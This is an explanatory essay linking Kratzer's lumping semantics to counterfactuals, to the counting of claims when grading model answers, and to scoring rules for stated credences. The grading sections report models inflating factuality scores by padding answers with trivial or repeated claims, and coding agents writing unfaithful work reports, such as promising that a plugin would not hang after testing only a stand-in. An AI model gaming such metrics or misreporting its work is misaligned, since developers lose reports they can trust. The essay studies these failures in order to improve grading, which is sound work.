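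Lumping is also vague. If a neighbour's house burnt down and the kitchen burnt with it, the proposition about the house lumps the one about the kitchen. If the same fire destroyed the barn, whether that was a separate fact depends on whether the barn was part of the house, and there may be no answer. Kratzer accepts this vagueness. If lumping helps to explain what certain sentences mean, she expects those sentences to be vague in the same cases.

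### "Or", "all" and laws

A disjunction with only one true disjunct lumps that disjunct. If Paula is buying apples and the Atlantic is not drying up, then "Paula is buying apples or the Atlantic is drying up" is true only in parts of the world where she is buying apples. If both disjuncts are true, the disjunction can be true in a part of the world where only one of them is true, so it need not lump either.

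Whether a general truth with "all" lumps its instances depends on which reading from the previous section one adopts. Suppose an orchard owner says that the only thing that is the case is that every tree in his orchard is laden with apples, and the lunatic points to one tree and objects that this tree is laden too. The objection is silly only if the general truth lumps the particular one. On the accidental reading it does, because any situation that makes the general truth true must contain every tree. On the radical reading, only the whole world makes the general truth true, so it also lumps the fact that the owner bought three cords of wood. On the generic reading, the general truth is true even in parts of the world without trees, so it does not lump the truth about this tree.

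Kratzer reserves the generic reading for laws and other regularities that are not mere coincidences, such as "All lobsters in boiling water are red." On this reading, a true regularity is true in every part of the world, so every truth lumps it. This is a problem for the counting method above, because the proposition that Paula painted a still life would lump the regularity about lobsters, and we would have to cross the regularity off the list. Anyone who counts facts this way should apply the method to particular facts and count laws separately.

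### Reasoning about what would have happened

Kratzer introduced lumping to explain counterfactuals, which are statements about what would or might be true if something else were. Arregui (2025), in *Counterfactuals*, traces the problem to Nelson Goodman, who proposed in 1947 that "If the match had been scratched, it would have lit" is true because the match's lighting follows from its being scratched, the laws of nature, and certain other facts, such as that the match was dry. It is hard to say which facts we may keep. If we keep the fact that the match did not light, we can infer that it would have been wet if it had been scratched. Goodman wanted to exclude facts that would have been false if the match had been scratched, but to identify them we must already know which counterfactuals are true.

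Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis avoided the question. Roughly, they held that a counterfactual is true if its second part holds in the worlds most similar to ours in which its first part holds. Kratzer objects that they leave similarity too vague. Suppose a keeper at the Hamburg zoo forgets to close a compound of zebras, giraffes and gazelles, and a zebra called John escapes. If a different animal had escaped, it might have been a gazelle. Yet a world in which another zebra escapes seems more like ours than one in which a gazelle does. Defenders of similarity can reply that this kind of resemblance does not count, but Kratzer wants a theory that explains why.

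Her own recipe goes back to Kratzer's *Partition and Revision* (1981). We start with the supposition and add truths about the actual world for as long as the result stays consistent. If every way of doing this eventually yields a set that implies q, q would have been the case. If some way never rules q out, q might have been the case. As Arregui notes, Lewis showed in 1981 that theories of this type can give the same truth conditions as theories based on similarity, but the former make explicit which facts we keep.

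Without lumping, the recipe gives absurd results. Suppose Paula is buying a pound of apples and the Atlantic is not drying up.

1. We suppose that Paula is not buying apples.
2. We add a truth, "Paula is buying apples or the Atlantic is drying up." This is consistent with the supposition.
3. Together, the two imply that the Atlantic is drying up. Whatever further truths we can consistently add, they will never rule this out.
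4. So "If Paula weren't buying apples, the Atlantic might be drying up" is true, which is absurd.

To fix this, Kratzer requires that whenever we add a truth, we also add everything it lumps. The disjunction in step 2 lumps "Paula is buying apples", which contradicts the supposition, so we cannot add the disjunction and never reach step 3.

The zebra case works the same way. "A zebra escaped", "A striped animal escaped" and "A male animal escaped" all lump "John escaped", because they are true only in parts of the world in which John escaped. If we suppose that a different animal escaped instead, we have to give up all three. We can keep "The keeper left the door open", because it does not lump "John escaped".

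In general, anyone who gives up a fact must also give up every truth that lumps it, but need not give up every truth that it lumps. For example, if Paula had not painted a still life, she might still have painted apples.

Kratzer uses this difference in direction to explain why some counterfactuals cannot be reversed. Suppose you and Otto are the only bored people in a room. If the two of you were not in the room, nobody there would be bored. But it does not follow that if nobody in the room were bored, you and Otto would not be there. "Exactly two people in the room are bored" lumps "You and Otto are in the room", so if we suppose that you are both absent, we have to give up both propositions. The second proposition does not lump the first, so if we suppose instead that nobody is bored, we can keep the proposition that you and Otto are in the room.

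### The triviality results

*On the Lumping Semantics of Counterfactuals* (Kanazawa, Kaufmann and Peters, 2005) criticised the formal version of this theory. *Making Counterfactual Assumptions* (Veltman, 2005) describes the findings as triviality results that reveal defects in the theory's formal set-up. A theory of counterfactuals is trivial if its definitions, applied strictly, remove the distinctions it was meant to explain.

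The 1989 definitions begin with a set of relevant truths, which must be graspable by humans and persistent, meaning that they remain true in larger situations. A set of premises is admissible if it contains the supposition, is consistent, and contains every relevant truth that its members lump. It must also contain every relevant truth that follows logically from its members other than the supposition. A "would" counterfactual is true if every admissible set can be extended to an admissible set that implies the counterfactual's second part.

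Together, these conditions can give the wrong result. Suppose again, contrary to fact, that Paula is not buying apples. "Paula is buying apples or she isn't" is true in every world, so it follows from any premises, and every admissible set must contain it. But in the actual world it is true only in the parts where she is buying apples, so it lumps "Paula is buying apples". Every admissible set must then contain that proposition too, which contradicts the supposition. So there are no admissible sets, and any claim about all of them is true by default. This makes "If Paula weren't buying apples, the Atlantic would be drying up" true, along with every other "would" counterfactual whose "if" clause is false.

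Kratzer had said that the relevant truths might have to meet further conditions, so whether the theory survives this argument depends on what those conditions are. She replied to the criticism in the same year, and her answer depended on which propositions may serve as premises. Arregui reports that in Kratzer's 2012 version the premises come from a base set that must not be redundant and whose members must be true, persistent and "cognitively viable". A ban on redundancy is a natural way to exclude "Paula is buying apples or she isn't", which adds nothing to any other premise.

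But the theory's predictions now depend on what counts as viable or redundant. Kratzer objected that similarity "stays vague where our intuitions are relatively sharp", and her critics can ask her to make these terms precise for the same reason.

The requirement to include logical consequences causes trouble in Kratzer's own example too. King Ludwig of Bavaria is in Leoni Castle whenever his flag is up and the lights are on. He is away, the lights are on, and the flag is down. If the flag were up, she says, the king would be in the castle. But we could instead keep the fact that he is away and conclude that the lights would be out, so she needs a reason to reject that alternative. The regularity and the king's absence imply "The flag is down or the lights are out." Since the lights are on, this disjunction lumps "The flag is down", which contradicts the supposition.

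The same argument counts against the conclusion she wants. The regularity and the fact that the lights are on imply "The flag is down or the king is in the castle." Since the king is away, this disjunction also lumps "The flag is down". If the argument rules out keeping the king's absence as a premise, it also rules out keeping the fact that the lights are on. To get the intended answer, she would need a reason to admit one disjunction as a premise and exclude the other.

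### Veltman's alternative

Veltman keeps the informal idea that "facts stand and fall together" but replaces the formal theory. He defines a basis for a world as a smallest set of particular facts that, together with the laws, implies all the other facts. To suppose that something had been otherwise, we remove just enough facts from the basis that the laws and the remaining facts no longer force the actual outcome, and then add the supposition. Facts that followed from the removed facts are lost too, unless something else in the basis supports them.

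A puzzle from Pavel Tichý shows how this works. Jones always wears a hat in bad weather, and in fine weather he decides at random. Today the weather is bad and he is wearing his hat. It seems wrong to say that he would still be wearing it if the weather were fine. The basis contains the bad weather but not the hat, because the law and the weather already determine that he wears it. Removing the fact that the weather is bad therefore also removes the fact that he is wearing his hat.

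Now suppose that Jones tosses a coin every morning to decide whether to wear his hat if the weather is fine. Heads means he wears it, and today the coin came up heads. The result of the toss is an independent fact, so it stays in the basis, and Jones would still have been wearing his hat if the weather had been fine.

Lumping does not seem to solve Tichý's puzzle. A part of the world that contains Jones and his hat need not contain the weather, so "Jones is wearing his hat" does not lump "The weather is bad", and we can give up the second proposition without giving up the first. The two theories also count facts differently. Under lumping, the bad weather and the hat are two facts, although one caused the other. Counting only the members of a basis would leave out the hat. That is reasonable for measuring how much independent information a description contains, but not for counting how many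 things happened.

Veltman agrees with Kratzer about the zebra but disagrees about King Ludwig. On his theory, if the flag were up, the lights might be out and the king might still be away. He defends this with a case that has the same logical structure. Three sisters share a bed that holds only two. Billie and Carol are in it, and Ann is on the floor. If Ann had been in the bed, we would not conclude that Carol would have been on the floor, since Billie could have been there instead.

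Many people will still share Kratzer's intuition about the king, and Veltman admits that he cannot explain the difference. One of his referees suggested that the flag and the lights are visible signs of something we cannot see. In the referee's variant, Carol is invisible, and a parent who looks in and sees Ann on the floor and Billie in bed might well say that if Ann had been in bed, Carol would have been on the floor.

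### Whether lumping can still count facts

The triviality results threaten the theory of counterfactuals, specifically its account of which truths we may keep when we suppose something false. They do not affect the definition of lumping, which refers only to parts of a world and what is true in them, and does not require a set of premises to contain its own logical consequences. The proposition that Paula painted a still life therefore lumps the proposition that she painted the apples, whichever theory of counterfactuals is right.

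Counting loses some support, however. Kratzer thought that stories about lunatics were of limited use as evidence, because phrases such as "the only thing I did" often sound unnatural, and she hoped that counterfactuals would be a better test. If the theory that connects lumping to counterfactuals fails, judgements about zebras and castles provide less evidence about which propositions lump which. That evidence could have helped with cases like the barn, though it isn't necessary in clear cases, where one event is plainly part of another.

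### Truthmaker semantics

Exact truthmaker semantics, which Kit Fine and others have developed, also describes what makes a sentence true, but it counts only what is wholly relevant to the sentence. Champollion's *Truthmaker Semantics and Natural Language Semantics* compares it with Kratzer's situation semantics, in which a situation where it is raining and snowing makes "It is raining" true. In truthmaker semantics, that combination is an exact truthmaker for "It is raining and snowing". It is only an inexact truthmaker for "It is raining" because it includes snow, though it has an exact truthmaker for that sentence as a part.

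The framework defines a relation of inclusion between contents that is stricter than entailment. A sentence A includes a sentence B if every truthmaker for A has a part that is a truthmaker for B, and every truthmaker for B is part of a truthmaker for A. "It is raining and snowing" includes "It is raining". "It is raining" entails "It is raining or the sun is shining" but does not include it. Fine applies the distinction to commands. "Post this letter" seems to follow from "Stamp this letter and post it", but "Post this letter or burn it" does not seem to follow from "Post this letter".

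Inclusion differs from lumping because it depends on all possible truthmakers. "Paula painted a still life" does not include "Paula painted apples", because some possible still lifes have no apples in them. But we can restate lumping in terms of truthmakers. Suppose a sentence is true in a situation if that situation contains one of its exact truthmakers. Then p lumps q in a world if p has at least one exact truthmaker there and every such truthmaker contains an exact truthmaker for q. Paula's painting of this still life contains her painting of the apples, so "Paula painted a still life" still lumps "Paula painted apples". Someone who prefers Fine's framework can still use lumping to count facts.

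Translating in the other direction, from situations to exact truthmakers, is less certain. Exact truthmakers need not be minimal, so we cannot always find them by taking the smallest situations in which a sentence is true. "It is raining, or it is raining and snowing" has the rain alone as one exact truthmaker and the rain together with the snow as another. For Kratzer, this sentence expresses the same proposition as "It is raining" because the two are true in the same situations, but truthmaker semantics distinguishes them. Champollion reports that philosophers and linguists disagree about whether situation semantics can recover exact truthmakers in some other way.

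Finer distinctions do not settle how to count. Champollion stresses that truthmaker semantics leaves many choices open and has no established standard. Suppose it is both raining and snowing, and each has one truthmaker. On one version of the theory, "It is raining or snowing" has two truthmakers, the rain and the snow. On another, their combination is a third. It also remains unclear whether the fire in the barn belongs to the event that makes "The house burnt down" true.

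## Counting the claims in a model's answer

Researchers usually grade a long answer by splitting it into short claims (claim decomposition), checking each claim against a source, and reporting the share that the source supports. The current form of this procedure comes from FActScore, which Min and colleagues published in 2023 and tested on biographies written by language models. A program divides a biography into sentences, a language model breaks each sentence into short claims, and another model compares each claim with passages from Wikipedia. If the passages support S of the T claims, the biography scores S/T.

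Splitting an answer into claims lets a grader give partial credit, but the amount depends on where the grader splits it. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a sentence that calls Charles Babbage a French mathematician, philosopher and food critic. Babbage was an English mathematician and philosopher. A grader who splits the sentence into four claims (French, mathematician, philosopher, food critic) scores it 2/4, while one who splits it into "Babbage was a French mathematician" and "Babbage was a philosopher and food critic" scores it 0/2, because each claim contains a mistake.

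### How much the splitting matters

Wanner and colleagues measured the effect by changing only how they split the FActScore biographies into claims. The biographies cover 500 people and come from twelve models. Across splitting methods, the average number of claims per biography ranged from 20.2 to 43.5, and the average score ranged from 24.1% to 35.3%.

Most of that range comes from one method, which builds claims from a grammatical parse and produces statements such as "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". Only 86% of its claims agreed with the sentence they came from. All the other methods scored between 33.0% and 35.3%. The coarsest and the finest both averaged 33.0%, although the finest produced twice as many claims. The parser also changed some rankings. GPT-4 scored 55.9% and ChatGPT 52.2% with FActScore's own splitting, but with the parser ChatGPT scored 36.8% and GPT-4 35.6%.

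Splitting a text into finer claims leaves its score unchanged if the numbers of true and false claims grow by the same factor, which seems to be roughly what happened on average in these biographies. Finer splitting raises the score if the true parts of the text are more detailed than the false parts. A report with k true claims about one repair and one false claim about the tests scores k/(k + 1), which is 50% when k is 1, 75% when k is 3 and 90% when k is 9.

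Current models make few outright mistakes when splitting answers into claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, a 2026 comparison of methods, two authors checked 410 extracted claims by hand and found one that misstated the original answer and three omissions. But the list of claims can change from run to run. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, studied VeriScore, a successor to FActScore that extracts only verifiable claims and checks them against web search results. Two runs on the same answers gave identical lists less than half the time. The choice of source for checking claims affected scores more than most changes in splitting did. When they checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of search results, scores for long answers fell by about twenty points.

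A faithful list can also contain claims that overlap. Wanner and colleagues favour very fine splitting, inspired by Bertrand Russell's logical atomism, in which each claim gives one property of an individual or one relation between two individuals. They require the sentence to make each claim, but they don't require the claims to be independent of each other. They rank methods by how many of these claims each method extracts per passage. Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, objects that a method could do very well on this measure by repeatedly paraphrasing the same claim.

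### Repetition and padding

Some repetition comes from the grading procedure. Nobody can check "He was a director" without knowing who he is, so graders often rewrite claims to stand alone. *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) points out that if a grader adds context to every sentence before splitting it into claims, two sentences about Quentin Tarantino can each yield "Quentin Tarantino is an American filmmaker", which counts twice.

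On the FActScore biographies, adding context first raised the average score from 33.0% to 44.6%. Repetition explains only part of the rise. After a filter called Core removed duplicates, the score was 40.9%, compared with 32.3% for filtered claims without added context. The added names probably account for much of the remaining difference, since a checker can match "Susan Sarandon has appeared in several television series" to the right person more easily than "She has appeared in several television series".

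A model can also inflate its own score. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) observe in *CORE* that a biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times would get full marks. They trained a small model, Mistral 7B, to write biographies full of obvious statements, and its FActScore rose from 54.0% to 83.0%. Training it to repeat itself gave a score of 78.0%. Their filter, Core, chooses which claims to check.

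1. Give each claim c a weight of −log P(c | H), where H is a set of statements that are true of almost any subject, such as "this person exists". A claim that is nearly certain given H has a weight close to zero, and a surprising claim has a large one.
2. Let x_i be 1 if the grader keeps claim i and 0 otherwise, and choose the x_i that make Σ w_i x_i as large as possible, where w_i is the weight of claim i.
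3. Never keep two claims if one entails the other (x_i + x_j ≤ 1 for every such pair).
4. Make sure that at least a set proportion of the kept claims follow from the sentences they came from.

If the list contains "Michael Collins was a pilot" and "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11", the second claim entails the first, so Core keeps only one of them, and the weights favour the more specific one. With Core, the ordinary biographies scored 49.6%, the obvious ones 36.2% and the repetitive ones 21.9%. The filter greatly lowered the inflated scores but lowered those of the ordinary biographies by only a few points.

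Training can also teach models to pad their answers. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes a model whose training rewarded only the share of its claims that were supported. That share rose by 24.7 points, but the model's answers beat those it gave before this training in only 43.5% of comparisons, and some of the added facts had little to do with the question. Adding a reward for relevance raised the win rate to 54.4% and kept most of the gain in accuracy.

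Amatya and colleagues examined this reward, whose main term is S/(1 + T), where S is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. With 80% of claims supported, an answer with five claims earns 4/6, or 0.67, while an answer with fifty earns 40/51, or 0.78. Among the methods that produced long answers, about two fifths of the answers contained true but irrelevant claims, and the reward rose with the number of such claims. Their own training run was much shorter than the original, and the reward stayed flat, so they found a loophole but did not show that a model learns to use it.

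### Newer ways to count

More recent work treats overlap between claims as a defect. *CREDENCE* (2026) requires that no two claims be near-paraphrases. Huang puts claims in the same cluster if one entails the other and measures variety by −Σ P(C) log P(C), where P(C) is the share of claims in cluster C. Four unrelated claims score log 4, the maximum for four claims, and four paraphrases of one claim score zero. Huang also measures whether the claims together cover the original text and whether each one follows from it, because a list of random statements would be varied too.

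*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) changes the unit to either a core fact, made up of a subject, a relation and an object, or a qualifier that adds a detail to it. "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments" has one core fact and two qualifiers, which makes three units. If only the year is wrong, the sentence still scores 2/3. The method counts a repeated unit once. From a sentence about Ronaldo winning two trophies with Corinthians, it may extract one core fact for each trophy and attach to both the qualifier that he played for Corinthians. These four units count as three.

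With the largest Qwen model tested, removing repetitions reduced the average distance to human scores from 0.085 to 0.082. Scoring each fact together with its qualifiers as one claim increased it to 0.092. These results favour small units, but the human scores were also calculated as shares of small claims, so the results cannot show whether small claims are the right thing to count.

Small units are not always easier to check. *MedSNIP* (2026) groups medical claims that depend on each other, such as the steps in a chain of causes and conditions. For such claims, rewriting each one to stand alone brought only 26% of the improvement that grouping did. But the model that grouped most gained recall and lost precision. On a set of short but complex claims, Liu and colleagues found that checking each claim whole worked slightly better than splitting it with their own method.

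### The coding agent's report

In Kratzer's definition, one true sentence lumps another when every part of the world that makes the first true also makes the second true. None of these methods uses lumping, and it gives a different count from all of them for the coding agent's report. "I fixed the login bug" lumps the other two sentences about the repair, because the fix consisted of the null check in auth.py. It does not lump "All tests pass", because the part of the session containing the edit need not contain any tests.

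| | "All tests" means the tests the agent ran | "All tests" means the full suite |
|---|---|---|
| Count every claim | 4/4 | 3/4 |
| Count lumped claims once | 2/2 | 1/2 |

Merging the claims about the repair lowers the score by 25 points in the right-hand column and has no effect in the left-hand one. Changing which tests the sentence is about lowers the agent's score by 25 points if we count every claim and by 50 if we merge them. The topic situation therefore affects the score at least as much as the number of claims does.

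*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) merges repeated statements only if they express the same proposition about the same state of the work. It also requires evidence to match the scope and conditions of the claim. In one case, an agent tested a rebuilt plugin with a stand-in for the real program, and the test passed in 19 milliseconds. The agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung as soon as the user tried it. The test result was genuine but did not support a claim about the real program. By the same standard, passing unit tests would not support a claim about the full suite.

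*AgentSWE* (2026) uses a more lenient rule for agents that build or improve other agents. It counts a final report as unsupported only if the records of the work contradict it. If the finished product later fails tests the builder never saw, that alone does not make a report about the development tests unsupported. This rule would suit the left-hand column of the table if the coding agent's sentence is about the tests it ran.

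Both studies also grade each report as a whole. Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of 435 reports (37%), and exactly one in 62 of those. Their test of an automatic detector covered 2,356 claims from 409 reports, almost six per report. If we counted claims, a report with one unfaithful claim among six would score 83%, which may give little warning to a developer whose decision depends on the unfaithful claim.

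### Whether lumping repairs the count

Lumping catches a kind of repetition that tests for entailment cannot. "I fixed the login bug", "I changed auth.py" and "I added a null check" do not entail each other, since an agent could fix a bug in another file or add a null check that fixes nothing. Huang's measure therefore gives the report's four sentences the highest variety score that four sentences can get. Core's ban on entailment would also keep all three claims about the repair. TriQua could represent them as one fact with two qualifiers, but it would still count three units.

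Other failures of these filters come from errors in detecting entailment, so they don't require a new relation. Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze report that several claims equivalent to "Dr. Dre was a rapper" survived Core. Those claims entail each other, but the program that tests for entailment didn't detect this. A program that tested for lumping could make similar mistakes.

Lumping also doesn't deal with irrelevant facts. If the agent added that the repository has a licence file, this would be a separate truth, so lumping would leave it on the list. A grader still needs something like Core's weights, or a test of relevance, to handle such facts.

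Unlike entailment, lumping depends on what happened. Suppose the agent had fixed the bug by changing a comparison in auth.py and had added a null check in another file for a different reason. Its first three sentences would still be true, but they would describe two edits. If a test in the full suite failed, the report would score 2/3 instead of 1/2. To know which score is right, a grader has to read the code changes. The record of a coding session normally includes them, but an encyclopedia article may not show whether two statements about someone's life describe one event or two.

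If a conjunction such as "I fixed the login bug and the unit tests pass" is true, it lumps both of its parts, although the repair and the test run are separate facts. An agent could then put everything it did into one long sentence and have it count as one claim. To prevent this, the grader should split conjunctions before looking for lumping.

The most serious limit is that only true claims lump anything. If the agent made no edit but still reported the fix, the file and the null check, all three claims would be false. None would lump another, so the grader would count three errors about one invented repair. A model graded this way would gain nothing by adding a true detail to a fact it had already reported, and would lose a point for each false detail, so it would do best to say little. Invented details make a false report more convincing, which is a reason to punish some errors more heavily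 but does not show that there were three of them.

### Judging lumping where the report would be true

A grader could instead ask whether the claims would lump each other if the report were true. If the agent had done what it described, one edit to auth.py would have fixed the bug. The three sentences would then describe one fact, so the grader counts the invented repair as one error. This way, the number of claims doesn't depend on whether the agent did the work.

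The report is true in many different worlds. In some, one edit makes all three sentences true, and in others, the null check had nothing to do with the bug. If the grader merges claims only when they lump in every world where the report is true, the three sentences count as separate claims, even for an agent that did exactly what it described. Considering only the worlds that the report most naturally describes avoids this, but then graders can disagree about which worlds those are.

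Merging claims before checking them can also hide the most important mistake. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that added calls to set up a database and reported that the tables would now exist. The agent had made the edit, but the set-up routine discarded every command, and the user got the same errors as before. If the login agent had added its null check but the page still crashed, two of its sentences about the repair would be true and one false. A grader who had already merged them would have to give all three the same verdict.

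Lumping relative to the actual world handles that case better. "I added a null check" lumps "I changed auth.py", while "I fixed the login bug" is false and stays separate, so the grader counts one true claim and one error. This suggests that the grader should check every claim before merging any. It can then merge true claims according to what actually happened, and false claims according to what the report most naturally describes. An invented repair would count as one error, and a real edit that failed to fix the bug would still get credit as an edit. This rule treats true and false detail more evenly, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement about which worlds are natural.

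### Logging everything a system believes

Anyone who wants to list a system's beliefs directly must also choose a unit. Chalmers proposes "thought logging", in which a separate program would list an AI system's attitudes over time, given a description of the system's algorithm, its internal states and perhaps its surroundings. His sample log for a chess program contains the goal of winning, a judgement with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself.

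Chalmers notes that a full log of a system's attitudes may be impossible because there may be infinitely many of them. If a system believes p, it arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. For example, an agent that believes it changed auth.py would also believe that it changed auth.py or the Atlantic is drying up. He suggests keeping the log finite by recording only active judgements, recording the most significant attitudes on some scale, or searching for attitudes that meet a chosen criterion.

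Either lumping or an entailment filter could remove these disjunctions. Lumping could do so because any part of a world that makes p true also makes "p or q" true. The two methods would differ over some beliefs, such as the agent's beliefs about its repair. A log has to include false beliefs, so we would need to judge lumping in the worlds that fit what the system believes, which is easier than finding the worlds that a report naturally describes. If the agent believes that it fixed the bug by adding a null check in auth.py, then "I fixed the login bug" lumps the other two claims in every world that fits its beliefs.

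But lumping alone cannot determine the log's entries. On Hintikka's account, someone who believes p and believes r also believes "p and r", which lumps both. Repeating this step produces a conjunction of everything the system believes. If we delete every belief that another belief lumps, only this conjunction remains, and the log has a single entry. A useful log would have to start from a list of simpler candidates, such as active judgements with their conjunctions split, and use lumping only to remove overlaps.

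Each entry would also need more than a sentence. Chalmers borrows a format from David Lewis that records the degree of belief or desire, the time, and the proposition that a sentence expresses in a particular context. For "All tests pass", the context would have to determine which tests the agent means, and the time would matter because the next edit might break one of them. Chalmers would like a fuller log to show a system's reasons too, by linking earlier attitudes to the later ones they helped produce. A link from "the unit tests pass" to "the full suite passes" would show a developer that the agent had drawn a conclusion its tests did not support.

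## Scoring stated credences by proposition and by world

If a test fails, an agent that gave "All tests pass" a credence of 0.99 was more wrong than an agent that gave it 0.6. A count of true and false claims does not reflect this difference, but a scoring rule does, because it assigns a number to each credence based on the outcome. Graders can apply such a rule to one proposition at a time or to a distribution over possible worlds, and this choice can change which of two forecasters scores better.

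### Rules for a single credence

The Brier score of a credence p is (p − y)², where y is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. It runs from 0, which is perfect, to 1. The logarithmic score is log p if the proposition is true and log(1 − p) if it is false, where log is the natural logarithm. A perfect log score is 0, and worse scores are more negative. The two rules differ most in how they penalize confident mistakes. A credence of 0.9 in a falsehood has a Brier score of 0.81 and a log score of −2.30. At 0.99 the scores are 0.98 and −4.61, and at 1 they are 1 and minus infinity.

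Both rules are strictly proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score only by stating their actual credence. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.8 that the full suite passes, and reports x. Its expected Brier score is 0.8(1 − x)² + 0.2x². This is smallest at x = 0.8, where it equals 0.16, while a report of 1 has an expected score of 0.20. Scoring by the plain distance between x and the truth would give an expected score of 0.8(1 − x) + 0.2x, or 0.8 − 0.6x, which is smallest at x = 1, so the agent would do best to claim certainty.

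The plain distance can also favor absurd credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* gives an example with three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Someone who gives each a credence of 1/3 scores 4/3 whatever happens, while someone who absurdly gives each a credence of 0 always gets a better, lower score of 1.

Properness also assumes that the answer key is right. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) consider a key in which a random share η of the answers is wrong. They show that, if true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a forecaster can improve its expected log score by keeping its forecasts between 2η/(1 + 2η) and 1/(1 + 2η). With 5% of answers wrong, that range is about 0.09 to 0.91. Doubt about what a sentence means could have a similar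 effect. An agent that is certain the unit tests pass, but unsure whether the grader will take "all tests" to mean the full suite, has a reason to report less than 1.

Calibration is a different standard, which a forecaster meets if, for every number x, a share x of the propositions in which it has credence x are true. Paleka and colleagues show how this standard can penalise useful forecasts. Suppose there are 100 cardinals, and one will become pope. A forecaster who gives each a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A second gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to each of the rest. The second forecaster is worse calibrated, because one in five of the favourites won rather than one in ten, but clearly knows more. The second also has the better (lower) Brier score, with a total of 0.85 over the 100 questions, compared with 0.99 for the first.

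Calibration also depends on which propositions a grader groups together. In *Accuracy Uncomposed*, Levinstein imagines someone who has a credence of 0.7 in each of a large set of claims about the weather in Bristol and an equally large set about toadstools. If 90% of the weather claims and 50% of the toadstool claims are true, this person is perfectly calibrated over the two sets combined but badly calibrated on each. Someone with a credence of 0.5 in everything is also perfectly calibrated on a list that includes the negation of every proposition on it.

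### From propositions to worlds

Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2009), in *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism I*, distinguish local from global inaccuracy. At a given world, local inaccuracy is the error of one credence in one proposition, and global inaccuracy is the error of a person's whole set of credences. To measure global inaccuracy, they treat the person's credences in the various worlds as the coordinates of a point. The actual world is also a point, with coordinate 1 for itself and 0 for every other world, and global inaccuracy depends on the distance between the two points.

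They argue that only quadratic measures, such as the Brier score, are legitimate at either level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that they give no reason for using straight-line distance rather than the sum of the differences, a sum that leads to the faulty rule above. Most work on the subject now assumes only that a measure is strictly proper, so the log score is also a candidate.

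These worlds can leave some questions open. Leitgeb and Pettigrew assume an agent whose concepts divide the possibilities into finitely many pieces, and they treat each piece as a world. For a grader, the pieces are atoms, the most specific outcomes that the questions distinguish. Suppose a coding agent gives 0.5 to the full suite passing, 0.3 to the unit tests passing while something else fails, and 0.2 to a unit test failing. If the second outcome occurs, the world-level Brier score is the sum of the squared errors on the three worlds, 0.5² + 0.7² + 0.2² = 0.78.

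Three worlds make eight propositions, one for each set of worlds. We could also score the agent's credence in every one of them.

| Proposition | Credence | True? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three outcomes | 0 | No | 0 |
| The full suite passes | 0.5 | No | 0.25 |
| The unit tests pass, but something else fails | 0.3 | Yes | 0.49 |
| A unit test fails | 0.2 | No | 0.04 |
| The unit tests pass | 0.8 | Yes | 0.04 |
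| Either everything passes or a unit test fails | 0.7 | No | 0.49 |
| Some test fails | 0.5 | Yes | 0.25 |
| One of the three outcomes | 1 | Yes | 0 |

The total is 1.56, exactly twice the world-level score. For coherent credences over n worlds, where n is at least 2, the total over all propositions is always 2^(n−2) times the world-level score:

1. Let d_i be the truth value of world i (1 if it is actual, 0 if not) minus the credence in it. The world-level score is Σ d_i². The truth values and the credences each add up to 1, so Σ d_i = 0.
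2. If the credences are coherent, the error on a proposition is the sum of d_i over the worlds in it. Squaring this sum gives a term d_i² for each of those worlds and a term d_i d_j for each ordered pair of them.
3. Each world belongs to 2^(n−1) propositions, and each pair of worlds belongs to 2^(n−2). Adding up all the squared errors therefore gives 2^(n−1) Σ d_i² + 2^(n−2) Σ d_i d_j, where the second sum covers pairs of different worlds.
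4. Because (Σ d_i)² = 0, the second sum equals −Σ d_i². The total is (2^(n−1) − 2^(n−2)) Σ d_i², which is 2^(n−2) Σ d_i².

If we score every proposition by Brier, we rank coherent forecasters the same way as if we scored their credences in worlds. The rankings can differ when we score only some of the propositions. Suppose a rival agent gives the three outcomes 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Its world-level score is 0.56, which is better than the original agent's 0.78. But if we score only the proposition that the unit tests pass, which is true, the rival gave it 0.6 and scores 0.16, while the original agent gave it 0.8 and scores 0.04. Every benchmark contains a limited list of questions, so its ranking depends on the list as well as on the forecasters.

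The log score has no such identity. When applied to worlds, it depends only on the credence in the actual world, which is 0.3 here, so the score is log 0.3 = −1.20. An agent with credences of 0.7, 0.3 and 0 would get the same score. Summed over all eight propositions, the log score is −4.24 for the original agent and −4.82 for this one. Dunn (2018), in *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*, therefore treats the two versions of the log score as different measures.

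### Scoring an outcome in stages

A grader could first ask whether the full test suite passed and, if not, whether the unit tests passed. The agent gives "no" a credence of 0.5 at the first step. Given that answer, its credence that the unit tests passed is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The total log score is log 0.5 + log 0.6 = log 0.3, the same as for a single question with three possible answers. The total is the same for any division into stages, because the conditional probabilities at each stage multiply to give the probability of the final outcome.

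The Brier score does change. If we count the errors on both answers at each step, as we did for the three worlds, the first step scores 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 and the second 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, for a total of 0.82 rather than 0.78. Asking about the unit tests first and then the rest of the suite gives about 0.86. The agent's credences and the facts are the same each time, so a grader who uses Brier has to decide how finely to divide the outcomes before comparing agents.

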